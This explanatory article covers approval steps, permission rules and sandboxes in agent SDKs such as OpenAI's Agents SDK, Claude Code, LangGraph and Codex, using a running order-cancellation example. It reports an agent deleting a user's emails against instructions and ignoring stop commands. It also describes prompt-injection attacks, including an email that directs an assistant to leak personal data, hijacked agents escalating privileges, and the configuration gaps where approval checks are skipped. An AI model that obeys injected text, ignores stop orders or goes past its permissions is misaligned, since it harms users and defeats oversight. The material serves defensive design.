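# Approval and confirmation steps in agent SDKs and computer-use systems

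## What is an approval step, and what could it guarantee?

An approval step is a point at which software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person or a policy decides on it. An agent here is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out those actions. Developers often start from an agent SDK, a software development kit that supplies a harness and lets them add their own tools and rules. Approval steps also appear in computer-use systems, where the agent operates a browser or desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing.

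### The agent loop

*Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation, gives a small but complete example of an approval step. A customer-support agent has one tool, `cancel_order`, which takes an order number. The developer has set `needsApproval` to true on that tool. The user writes "Cancel order 123."

The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's message, the developer's instructions and a description of each tool, and the model generates a response. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the response is either a final answer to the user or a tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments, here `cancel_order` with the number 123. The order has not changed yet, because the model has only produced text.

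Next the harness checks the call. Because the approval setting is on, it records an interruption, pauses the run and passes the pending call to the developer's application for a decision, instead of running the function at once. In a real support department, an employee might look up the order and decide, or a policy might approve any cancellation before dispatch. OpenAI's sample code prints a line saying that approval is required, then approves every pending call in a loop. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it shows that the SDK only ensures that a decision comes before the cancellation. The application determines who decides and how carefully.

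After an approval, the harness runs the function, adds the output ("Cancelled order 123") to the conversation and queries the model again. After a rejection, the harness does not run the function. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, which packages the loop behind its coding agent Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. A complex task can take dozens of iterations, so a rejection blocks only one call, and the model can still pursue the same goal with another.

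### Four controls that can look alike

A confirmation request is any question to the user before an action, such as "Shall I cancel order 123?", whether or not software enforces the answer. The question may come from the model in conversation or from a harness that is holding back the tool call. An employee who reads it on a screen cannot tell which from the wording. Two other controls, permission rules and outside limits, may not involve a question.

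| Control | What happens to order 123 | If the model ignores its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Question in conversation | The model asks the user before it calls `cancel_order` | Fails: the model can make the call without asking |
| Approval step | The harness withholds the call until a person or policy decides | Holds for calls that pass through the step |
| Permission rule | The harness applies a stored rule that allows, denies or asks about `cancel_order` calls | Holds for calls that the rule matches |
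| Outside limit | The order system refuses, because the agent's credential covers only undispatched orders and 123 has left the warehouse | Holds, even if someone approved the call |

Asking for approval in conversation can fail, as Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, found in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, a personal agent, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting her emails anyway. According to her explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The summary left out the instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's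 *Incident 1542*, the agent also continued despite repeated commands to stop. The account is Yue's own, but the cause is plausible, because Anthropic warns developers that compaction may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation.

Models usually respect a refusal they can see. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 rejections each in a simulated shop, with no software to block forbidden calls, and the models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. With 100 trials per model, the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each. A more important caveat is that these models could see the whole history, while Yue's agent, by her account, could not.

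An attacker may also try to make the model disregard its instructions through prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page, file or tool result to give the agent instructions its user never gave. For the support agent, it could arrive in a customer's message or an attached document. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens the most effective attacks to social engineering. It reproduces a 2025 example, an email disguised as a routine follow-up on a restructuring, with instructions for the recipient's assistant to send an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked half the time in testing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5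 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models resist better. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, reported no successful attack across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even a low success rate matters for a support agent, which may read thousands of messages from strangers. In December 2025, The Decoder reported, OpenAI took the view that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

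Approval steps and permission rules do not depend on the model's cooperation in this way. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the software enforces the rules, while instructions in a prompt or in a project's CLAUDE.md file (standing notes for the model) shape only what the model tries to do. The harness looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, which leads to an approval step, and then an allow rule. It applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic cautions that a rule about shell commands is not a security boundary around a program, because the rule compares text and a differently worded command can run the same program.

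An outside limit like the one in the table's last row is called an authorisation boundary. It defines who may do what to which resource, and it holds whatever the model outputs. One common form is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Another is a credential with narrow powers. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, treats sandboxing and approval as separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and get permission before crossing them. OpenAI's essay on prompt injection makes a similar point about human support staff. Customers sometimes deceive staff, so the company's systems cap the refunds staff can give.

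*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests what happens without such a limit. The experimenters built a runtime based on what they consider common practice. The main agent held one broad credential and passed it unchanged to its helper agents and tools, and it relied on its own reasoning to decide what was permissible. A hijacked agent succeeded at all four kinds of misuse they tried, including reusing an old access token and escalating its own privileges. The test assumes the agent has already been hijacked, so it measures how far the damage could spread, not how often an agent falls for an attack.

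Outside limits don't cover everything either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), must enforce their own guardrails. A sandbox around the support agent's computer would not protect order 123 if `cancel_order` acts on a remote system. And a credential that lets the agent cancel undispatched orders also lets it cancel the wrong one. Only someone who knows what the customer wanted can catch that mistake, which is the best reason to have an approval step as well as outside limits.

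### How common these controls are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026, including coding agents, computer-use agents and enterprise platforms. It found that 16 had scope configuration, meaning user-set limits on resources such as tools, files and networks. Fifteen had runtime approval, the paper's name for the approval step, and 14 had policy specification, in which someone writes rules for the agent. Many products, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, combine all three.

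The survey uses public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so it may miss controls that vendors don't disclose. It also counts a mechanism as present even if it is weak. Wang and colleagues rank ways of enforcing written policies by reliability. Self-compliance, where the policy sits in the prompt and only the model enforces it, ranks lowest. They consider it no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A second model that checks the first ranks next, followed by hooks in the framework and rule engines that run without a model, and finally limits in the operating system or cloud platform. Five of the 14 production policy layers relied on self-compliance.

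The paper goes further and treats the industry's convergence on these controls as evidence that human participation works better than automated judgement. Widespread adoption isn't enough to show this, because a vendor may ship a prompt because it is easy to build, and the paper itself calls current human participation "broken". Its claim that no deployed system relies on a model alone to determine whether an action is safe is also out of date. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

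### Five conditions for a guarantee

According to Deng and colleagues, a decision should ensure that rejected work does not happen and that approved work finishes. Approved work can fail to finish when a harness pauses and resumes badly, and a customer whose approved cancellation never goes through has a legitimate complaint. But an approval protects the user mostly by preventing rejected work and keeping approved work within the limits of what the user approved. This protection depends on five conditions.

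1. The action reaches the step. The setting on `cancel_order` guards that one function. If the agent also has a general tool for editing the order database, a cancellation made there raises no question. OpenAI points out a comparable gap in its SDK's guardrails, which are automatic checks on input, output and tool use. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. The company's advice is to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

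2. Nothing runs before the decision, and a rejection stops the action. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 comparable public workflows from n8n, an automation platform, once with an approval and once with a rejection. Four carried out the action after the rejection. Three of these never tested the answer at all, and went on to send a customer reply, queue a video or publish a social-media post. The fourth took its rejection branch and then recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval gate, so a check that merely looked for one would have passed them. The researchers had picked workflows with approval paths they could interpret, and 4 in 59 is no estimate for n8n as a whole.

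3. The reviewer can understand the request. "cancel_order, 123" identifies the order exactly and tells a person next to nothing about whose it is, what is in it or whether the customer meant a different one. Wang and colleagues found that the barest prompts ask only whether to allow the action, and that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line. Fuller displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, accompany the less common kinds of approval. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts pile up, makes a thin request thinner still.

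4. The approved action is the one that runs. This requires a binding, a link that ensures an approval can serve only for the exact action the reviewer saw. Deng and colleagues tested a change of mind with simulated bank transfers in Agno, an agent framework. The user approved one transfer, then withdrew it and approved another in a follow-up message. The withdrawn transfer went out in all four such cases with each of the three models, because the framework executed the confirmed call before it processed the new text.

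5. The effects stay within what the user authorised. In a companion test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. A different payment, also authorised, settled first and used up the margin. The transfer ran regardless, again in all four cases with each model, although it was exactly the transfer the user had approved. Matching an action to its approval therefore isn't enough when the approval came with terms: something has to check those terms again at the moment of execution. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends comparing the target, arguments, calling identity and time window of each sensitive call with the written scope before it runs. It also recommends separate limits on files, networks and identities, and a harness that refuses the action if the review times out.

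## How does an SDK pause an agent and resume it after a decision?

An employee might approve a cancellation in two seconds or leave it until Monday. In the meantime, the harness has to keep `cancel_order` from running and preserve the agent's progress. Most agent SDKs do this by stopping the run, giving the application a description of the pending call and a saved copy of the run's state, and resuming from that state once the application returns a decision. They differ in how much code runs again after the pause, so in some of them a careless developer can end up refunding a customer twice.

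### From a tool call to a decision

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval by setting `needsApproval` (`needs_approval` in Python). The value can be true, as it is for `cancel_order`, or a function that examines each call and returns true or false. In OpenAI's Python guide, *Human-in-the-loop*, the function for a `send_email` tool requires approval when the subject line contains the word "refund".

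When the model requests a marked tool, the process has six steps.

1. The SDK evaluates the approval setting. If the result is false, it runs the tool.
2. If the result is true, the SDK looks for a stored decision on this call, which it identifies by a call ID. If it finds one, it follows it without asking again.
3. If it finds none, it records an approval item and leaves the tool alone. The item holds the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments.
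4. At the end of the turn, the SDK pauses the run and returns all such items in a list called `interruptions`, together with a resumable state. The final output can stay empty at this point, as OpenAI's *Results and state* explains, because the run hasn't finished.
5. The application calls `approve` or `reject` on each item.
6. The application passes the updated state back to the function that started the run, and the run continues from the point of interruption.

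The last step resumes the old run from its state, so the SDK can execute the tool call it already has. If the approval were sent to the model as a new message, such as "yes, go ahead", the model would have to interpret it and produce the call again, perhaps with a different order number.

An approval normally covers one call ID, so a later call to cancel order 124 in the same run needs its own approval. The application can instead pass `alwaysApprove: true`, which approves every later call to that tool until the run ends, whatever the arguments. An employee who chooses this option for order 123 therefore also approves cancelling order 124. OpenAI's *RunState*, the reference page for the saved state, describes the record of approvals as either a list of call IDs or a single true value. There is also a matching `alwaysReject` option.

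After a rejection, the SDK sends the model some text in place of the tool's result. The application can write this text for each call. Otherwise the SDK uses the developer's general error formatter, if there is one, or a default sentence. Text written for the call is more useful than a bare refusal because it can include the next step, as in "Order 123 has already shipped, so offer a return."

Code can approve or reject some tool calls without a person. According to the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the local shell tool, the tool that applies patches to files, and hosted MCP tools (tools on a remote server that OpenAI's API calls on the application's behalf) each accept a callback function that approves or rejects a call immediately, so the run continues without pausing. Ordinary function tools such as `cancel_order` have no such callback, but an application can still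 approve their interruptions in a loop, as OpenAI's sample code does. Because code can give the approval in both cases, a log entry that reads "approved" doesn't prove that a person read the request.

### A run with two pending calls

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to cancel order 123 and tell the customer that a refund is coming. The model calls two tools in one turn, `cancel_order` with the number 123 and `send_email` with the subject "Your refund for order 123". `cancel_order` always needs approval, and `send_email` needs it here because of the word "refund". The SDK runs neither, and `interruptions` contains two items.

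A supervisor approves the cancellation but wants to check the wording of the email with a colleague. OpenAI's SDK lets an application resume a run with only some of the items resolved, so the application records the one approval and passes the state back. The SDK runs `cancel_order`. The email still has no decision, so the run pauses again with one item in the list. An hour later the supervisor approves the email, the application resumes the run, and the email goes out. The model can then write its final reply using both results.

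The order of decisions matters because the SDK treats the cancellation and the email as independent, and the approval flow doesn't record that the email makes sense only after the cancellation. If the supervisor had approved the email and left the cancellation open, the customer would have heard about a refund on an order that was still on its way. The application has to enforce such a dependency itself, for instance by hiding the email until the cancellation has succeeded.

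### Approvals inside nested agents

The OpenAI SDK lets one agent hand the conversation to another, or use another agent as a tool through the `asTool` method. In a support system, a front-desk agent could call an order specialist as a tool, and the specialist could then call `cancel_order`.

The developer can require approval before the specialist starts, and the specialist's own tools can require approval while it is running. These approvals are separate, so an employee who lets the specialist start has not yet agreed to cancel order 123.

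Both kinds of request appear in the `interruptions` of the outermost run, so the application only has to check one place. It records the decision on the outer state and resumes the original top-level agent, not the specialist. The saved state keeps the specialist's unfinished run under its tool name and call ID, so the SDK can resume the work inside the specialist's run. The approval item also names the agent that made the request. If the screen shows that name, the reviewer should be able to notice when a cancellation comes from an agent that shouldn't be handling orders.

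### When the decision takes days

An application can convert the paused agent's state to text, store it in a database, and rebuild it in another process when the decision arrives, so it doesn't have to keep a server running while it waits. The text contains everything needed to continue: the user's original input, the model's responses, the tool results so far, the current agent's name, guardrail results, unfinished nested runs, and any decisions already made. It also contains the application's context object, which might hold a customer's record or an access token.

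OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat that context as stored data and keep secrets out of it. The SDK leaves out the API key for tracing, its logging service, unless the developer asks to include it. Python developers can supply a fresh context when they reload a run, but the old one stays in the text already saved in the database. It is safer to leave credentials out and supply them again when the run resumes.

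Tampering is a more serious risk than disclosure, because the saved text holds both the pending arguments and the decisions. Anyone who can edit it can change what the agent will do and what the record shows a person agreed to. OpenAI advises developers to use the `approve` and `reject` methods and not to alter the state directly, although the reason it gives is unexpected behaviour, not security. *Trusted Message History*, from the documentation for the Strands Agents SDK, warns that if the most recent message in the history is a tool call, the Python version runs that tool at once, without consulting the model. It advises loading history only from storage that the application alone can write to. Miggo's *CVE 2026 28277*, a vulnerability record for the LangGraph framework, recommends restricting write access to saved runs and changing credentials after a suspected compromise. For the support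 agent, this means that the state of the run stays on the company's server, and the reviewer's browser gets only a description of the request and an identifier for answering it.

The agent's code may change during the wait. If a developer deploys a new `cancel_order` on Sunday that also requires a reason, a call saved on Friday won't include one. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and sending each saved run to the matching code. For JavaScript, it suggests installing two versions of the SDK side by side. The saved state also has a format version, from 1.0 to 1.8 in the current reference, but this only helps the SDK read the data. If the new `cancel_order` instead takes the same argument as before but adds a restocking fee, the saved call will load without an error and charge a fee the reviewer never saw.

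Google is stricter about its Agent Development Kit (ADK). Google's *Resume stopped agents* says developers should not modify a stopped workflow before resuming it. Google also documents an integration with Restate, a system for running long-lived programs. Restate keeps each deployment as a fixed snapshot, so runs that began on an old version finish on it, and new requests go to the latest.

According to Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, its approval gate can wait for months without keeping the agent running. A wait that long may suit an expense claim, but it is of little use for an order that ships tomorrow. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a sample that adds a time limit, which survives a server crash, and cancels the action if nobody answers in time. If an SDK only waits, the developer has to decide whether to set a limit and what happens when it expires. Without one,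 someone could approve an order cancellation three weeks late, which may be worse than not cancelling at all.

### How other SDKs pause and resume

Google, Microsoft and LangChain, a company that makes widely used agent software, each have their own version of the pause. LangChain has two. Its *Interrupts* page covers LangGraph, in which developers build an agent as a graph of steps called nodes, any of which can stop to ask a question. Its *Human-in-the-loop* page covers ready-made middleware, code between the model and its tools that applies the same mechanism to selected tool calls. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* covers its ADK, and Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* covers its Agent Framework. OpenAI also has a separate approval process for MCP tools in its Responses API, the interface through which applications call its models, and documents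 it apart from the SDK.

| System | What pauses | Where the state lives | Does code before the pause run again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The run, before the marked tool starts | In the resumable state, which the application keeps | No |
| LangGraph interrupts | The node that asks the question | In a store called a checkpointer, under a thread ID | Yes, from the top of the node |
| LangChain middleware | The matching tool calls, before they start | In the same checkpointer | Any test of whether to ask runs again |
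| Google ADK, yes-or-no setting | The tool call | In the session | No, because the confirmation comes before the function |
| Google ADK, question inside the tool | The tool function, partway through | In the session | Yes, from the top of the function |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The run ends with a request, and a new run carries the answer | In a session, or in messages the caller sends again | No, because the function has not started |
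| MCP approvals in the Responses API | The call to the remote server | In OpenAI's stored response, or in items the caller sends again | No |

LangGraph's way of resuming is the most likely to surprise a developer, because it reruns code. When a node calls `interrupt`, the framework raises an exception, saves the state and waits indefinitely. After the answer arrives, it restarts the node from its first line, and `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing, so any code before that call runs twice. If the node calls a smaller graph that contains the `interrupt` call, the code in the outer node repeats too.

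This method has two other consequences. First, a catch-all error handler around the question can catch the exception and prevent the graph from pausing. Second, when a node asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. Suppose a node asks about each order in a list, and the employee says yes to the first, order 123. If 123 is no longer on the list when the node restarts, the first question is now about order 124, and LangGraph applies the yes for 123 to it. LangChain therefore warns against looping over lists that can change. Saving the list before the first question avoids the problem.

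LangChain's middleware is easier to use, since the developer only lists the tools that need review. A reviewer can approve a call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in the tool's place. Responding is meant for tools that ask the user something. It is a poor way to refuse a call, because the model receives the response as a successful result and might tell the customer that order 123 is cancelled. After an edit, the middleware tells the model that a person deliberately replaced the call and that it should not repeat the original. LangChain still advises small edits, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and call the tool again.

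Developers can add a `when` test so that the middleware pauses only some calls for review. The test runs again on resumption. If it returned true before the pause but now returns false, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, a test might require review for cancelling orders worth more than $100 and look up the current value each time. Order 123 is worth $120 when the agent tries to cancel it. While the request waits, the customer returns one item and the value falls to $80. The supervisor rejects the cancellation, but the test now returns false, so the tool cancels the order anyway. To prevent this, LangChain says the test must give the same result for the same call. A test that depends only on the call's arguments will do so, but one that reads a live database may not.

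In Google's ADK, a developer can require a yes or no with a single setting, or with a function that decides when to ask, for example for reimbursements above $1,000. For richer answers, the tool itself requests confirmation and returns a "waiting" status, and the ADK calls the function again when the reply arrives. The reply must carry the ID of the request it answers. With this second form, the developer must write the code to handle a refusal, which Google's TypeScript example of a reimbursement tool doesn't do. The example asks for confirmation unless it finds a positive answer, so as written a "no" leads to the same question again. Google labels the whole feature experimental, and it doesn't work with the ADK's database or Vertex AI session stores, which limits its use for long waits.

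Microsoft's framework ends the run with an approval request instead of suspending it, and the application starts a new run with the answer. If the application doesn't use a session to keep the conversation, it has to send back the original question, the approval request and the decision together. The caller is then responsible for the history, and if it builds that history from data sent by a customer's browser, it has the trust problem Strands Agents describes. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, uses the same pattern, in which one run ends with a question and another carries the responses.

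By default, OpenAI's Responses API requests approval before it shares any data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one call. The application sends the decision in a new request that refers to the earlier response by its ID. Developers can turn off approval requests for particular tools or for a whole server. The API never stores the server's access token, so the application has to supply it with every request, including the one that carries the approval.

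### Cancelling order 123 twice

Running code again is harmless if the code only reads data, but it causes problems if the code changes something outside the agent, for example by charging a card or sending a message. Suppose cancelling order 123 also refunds $120 to the customer. There are two common ways for the refund to happen twice.

In LangGraph, a side effect placed before the pause runs again when the agent resumes, because the answer restarts the node. For example, a node might issue a refund and then ask whether to email the customer. When the person answers, the refund goes out again. LangChain gives a milder example, in which a node creates a new audit record before each question and fills the log with duplicates. It suggests moving the side effect after the question, putting it in a separate node, or writing it so that repeating it changes nothing. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs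 on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a user named Setu calls splitting every such node in two "ceremony forced by the runtime" and asks for a supported way to detect a resumed node. Setu had found an internal flag, but it also switches on when the framework retries a failed node, so it doesn't reliably show whether a person has answered.

The other cause is a crash at the wrong moment, which can affect any SDK. The harness sends the cancellation to the order system, which cancels the order and pays the refund, but the harness crashes before it can record the result. When it restarts, its records show an approved call with no outcome, so it runs the call again. The approval is genuine, but it doesn't limit how many times the call can run. Google warns that its resume feature runs a tool at least once and possibly more than once, and that developers should change tools such as purchases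 to check for duplicates. *Replay and resume*, from the documentation of the small agent framework Loomflow, describes the same problem with a payment that the provider receives just before the process crashes.

The usual defence is an idempotency key, a unique label that the tool sends with the request. On the first request with a given key, the order system cancels the order, pays the refund and stores the result under that key. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the stored result without repeating the cancellation or refund.

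The key must be the same on both attempts. If `cancel_order` generates a random key each time it starts, the second attempt gets a new key and the customer gets a second refund. The tool call's ID works better, provided the SDK saves it with the run, because repeating the approved call then reuses the same key. It won't help if the model mistakenly makes a new call to cancel order 123, since that call has a new ID. A key built from the action and the order number, such as "cancel-123", would prevent the duplicate refund in this case too. It suits cancellation, which should happen only once per order, but would be wrong for partial refunds, where a customer may be owed two.

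When an order system doesn't accept such keys, a tool can look up the order first and stop if it is already cancelled. This catches most repeats, but two attempts running at the same time can both pass the check before either cancels the order. Akka's vendor guide *Durability and failure* notes that teams that run into duplicate payments also record completed requests in tables and build jobs to reconcile the accounts afterwards.

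### What the pause guarantees

The OpenAI SDK waits for the application to record a decision before executing a tool call, but only if the developer has marked the tool for approval and the approval rule applies to that call.

An approval setting doesn't ensure that the developer marked the right tools or wrote the right condition. The email rule in OpenAI's Python guide checks for "refund" in the subject line, so a message with the subject "Order 123" and a promise of a $500 refund in its body would go out without review. The rule is only an illustration, but conditions of this kind are hard to get right. The setting is also unavailable in some environments. According to the same guide, the shell tool has no approval options when it runs in an environment hosted by OpenAI.

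Guardrails fill part of this gap, but OpenAI warns that those set on an agent don't run on every call. If a front-desk agent hands a customer to an order agent, which then hands over to an agent that writes the reply, neither the input nor the output guardrail checks the order number that the order agent passes to `cancel_order`. Developers can run an input guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then have started work before the guardrail rejects the input. OpenAI recommends the blocking setting when starting the agent is itself costly or risky. Applications built with the Agents SDK also don't inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex.

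The pause also doesn't establish that the person who answered had the authority to do so. The SDK's `approve` method takes the pending item and an option to approve later calls, but it has no field for who is approving. In Google's reimbursement example, the tool asks for a manager's approval for amounts over $1,000, and after any positive answer it reports that a manager approved the payment. The code doesn't check that the answer came from a manager. The example's instructions have the agent ask the user to confirm, and the user may well be the employee who wants the money. The application has to verify the reviewer's authority before it calls `approve`. It should require the reviewer to log in, check that their role covers cancellations of this size, and record their name with the decision.

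## Which actions reach a person, and which run without asking?

Approval code can only act on the requests it receives. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the developer writes this code as a callback function named `canUseTool`, which might show every request to an employee or send only cancellations above $100 to a supervisor. Claude Code, the SDK's harness, calls the function only when no earlier check has allowed or denied the request. If a setting has already approved `cancel_order`, a $2,000 cancellation goes through without reaching the supervisor, and a developer reading the callback's code would see nothing wrong.

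### The order of checks

Anthropic documents six steps for each tool call.

1. Hooks run. A hook is the developer's own code, which Claude Code runs at a fixed point, in this case just before a tool call. It can deny the call or pass it on. If it returns "allow", steps 2 and 3 still apply.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call, whatever the hook returned.
3. A matching ask rule sends the call directly to the callback, so an allow rule further down can't approve it.
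4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, can approve entire classes of calls.
5. A matching allow rule approves the call. At this step Claude Code also approves calls that need no permission, such as reading a file in the agent's working directory.
6. `canUseTool` decides whatever remains.

In May 2026 the same Anthropic page, then titled *Configure permissions*, listed only five steps and mentioned ask rules in passing. A developer working from the old list could easily miss that an ask rule takes precedence over the permission mode.

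Deny rules have an exception too. Users can install mods, which are add-ons whose code can take part in these decisions. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the machine has no organisation-managed settings and no Team or Enterprise login. A company that relies on deny rules should therefore deploy them through managed settings.

Suppose the support agent gets `cancel_order` from an MCP server named `orders`, so the tool's full name is `mcp__orders__cancel_order`. The session runs in the default mode and has no hooks. Three calls would go as follows.

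| Step | Read `returns-policy.md` in the working directory | Cancel order 123, with an allow rule for the tool | Run `rm -r exports`, with a deny rule for `rm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | None | None | None |
| Deny rules | No match | No match | Blocked |
| Ask rules | No match | No match | |
| Permission mode | Passes it on | Passes it on | |
| Allow rules | Runs, because it needs no permission | Runs, because the rule matches | |
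| `canUseTool` | Not called | Not called | Not called |

Reading a file is the least worrying of these, but some reads can do harm. In Claude Code, no allow rule can approve network paths, because on Windows just looking one up can send the user's credentials to another computer.

The cancellation is the most likely to surprise a developer. The allow rule may have come from an option called `allowedTools`, which lists the tools that need no further approval. A developer could misread the name as a list of all the tools the agent has, but the agent can still call tools that aren't on it. An entry of `mcp__orders__*` would approve every tool on the order server, including any that its developers add later.

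To require a person's approval for the cancellation again, the developer can remove the entry or add an ask rule for the tool. The TypeScript SDK also has an `always_ask` setting for custom tools, which no allow rule can override. This setting is weaker than an ask rule because some permission modes can still approve the call before the callback runs.

The deny rule for `rm` also matches when the command is part of a longer line or inside a loop. A deny rule that names `Bash` with no pattern blocks the whole shell tool, and Claude Code removes it from the list of tools given to the model.

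### What each permission mode skips

The mode strongly affects how many calls reach a person. The table follows Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the current SDK page.

| Mode | What runs without a person | What still stops or asks |
|---|---|---|
| `default` (also called Manual) | Reads and read-only commands | Any other call that no rule settles |
| `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` in the working directory | Other tools, and writes to protected folders such as `.git` |
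| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves | Edits to source files, even if an allow rule covers them |
| `auto` | Actions that a classifier lets through | Ask rules, and actions that the classifier blocks |
| `dontAsk` | Pre-approved calls, and calls that need no permission | Everything else, which Claude Code denies |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Deny rules, ask rules, hooks and a few protected actions |

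Despite its name, the `acceptEdits` mode also lets an agent delete files without asking. An agent working in a folder of customer exports could delete them all, and version control would restore only the files that someone had committed.

Plan mode holds back edits while the agent researches and writes a proposal. According to Anthropic, when users approve the plan in the interactive version of Claude Code, they also choose the mode for carrying it out. One option lets the user review each edit by hand, and another switches to auto mode. If the session started with bypass enabled, the user can also turn off further prompts. A user who doesn't read the options closely may agree to much more than the plan.

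In `bypassPermissions` mode, an allow list doesn't limit anything. A developer who lists only `Read` and turns on this mode still allows shell commands and file edits, because the mode approves them at step 4, before Claude Code checks the list. Only deny rules, ask rules and hooks restrict what the mode approves. Subagents, which a main agent starts, inherit the mode. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Even there, the mode still prompts before a few actions, such as an `rm` command that it detects as deleting the user's home directory, though users can turn that prompt off.

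### When nobody can answer

A callback can wait indefinitely for a decision. If a server can't keep the process alive that long, the developer can use a hook that returns `defer`. According to Anthropic, the process then exits and resumes from the saved session once someone has decided.

If there is no callback, Claude Code denies the calls that would have needed one. This has been reliable only since version 2.1.302. Before that, some SDK runs with no stated mode could start in auto mode, where a classifier decided instead. A developer who wants denials should set the mode explicitly.

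For unattended agents, Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` with a list of approved tools. A support agent that works overnight could have order lookups and draft replies on its list. If it tries to cancel order 123, `dontAsk` denies the call, and the agent can leave the case for the morning staff. The customer has to wait and the order may ship in the meantime, but that is easier to fix than a wrong cancellation. The mode also denies calls that match an ask rule, since nobody is there to approve them.

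Claude Code handles an absent user similarly. In auto and bypass modes, its terminal prompt for deleting a critical folder has a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if the user doesn't answer in time. After three such prompts go unanswered, it stops showing them and immediately denies further deletions of that kind.

### The warning about an unused callback

The TypeScript SDK can detect some configurations in which the callback will rarely or never run, and it issues the warning `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED` once, when the program sets up the query. The two triggers are `bypassPermissions` mode and an `allowedTools` entry that consists only of a tool name, such as the allow rule for `mcp__orders__cancel_order`.

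The warning doesn't block anything, and calls can skip the callback without triggering it. It doesn't appear for `acceptEdits` mode or for entries with a pattern, such as `Bash(ls *)`. The check also can't detect allow rules in settings files, so if the same rule for `cancel_order` is in the project's settings file, the cancellation skips the callback without a warning.

A check that must run on every call to a tool belongs in a hook at step 1. The $100 limit would work there even with the allow rule in place. Anthropic points out that hooks need some care too. If a hook's code crashes, the call by default continues to the next step, where the allow rule would approve the cancellation. The developer can set `onFailure` to `"block"` (`on_failure` in Python) so that a crash stops the call. A hook that takes too long blocks the call regardless of this setting. The hook also has to match the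 right tools, because one that guards the file-writing tools won't run when the agent writes the same file with a shell command.

### Codex separates the question from the limit

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval mainly when a command would go outside its sandbox, whereas Claude Code asks depending on the tool and its arguments. In Codex, the sandbox mode sets the sandbox's limits, and the approval policy determines whether Codex asks. The main combinations below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

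| Sandbox mode | With the policy `on-request` | With the policy `never` |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads freely, and asks before edits, commands or network access | Only reads |
| `workspace-write` | Edits files and runs commands in the project, and asks before going outside it or using the network | Does the same work in the project, and can't ask to go further |
| `danger-full-access` | Has no sandbox edge at which to ask | Runs commands without limits or questions |

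The policy names can mislead, because a policy's effect depends on the access setting it is paired with. `never` is safe enough with `read-only`, a combination that OpenAI suggests for automated test runs. `on-request` produces very few prompts with `danger-full-access`. The `granular` policy keeps some categories of prompt and automatically rejects the rest.

Codex's `untrusted` policy ran known-safe reads without asking and asked before commands that could change something. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the policy in August 2026. No remaining policy does the same job when the project folder is writable, so developers who want Codex to ask before a particular command have to write a rule for it. Crosley tested old configurations and found that Codex won't start until the user removes the setting, which is inconvenient but much better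 than silently running with fewer prompts.

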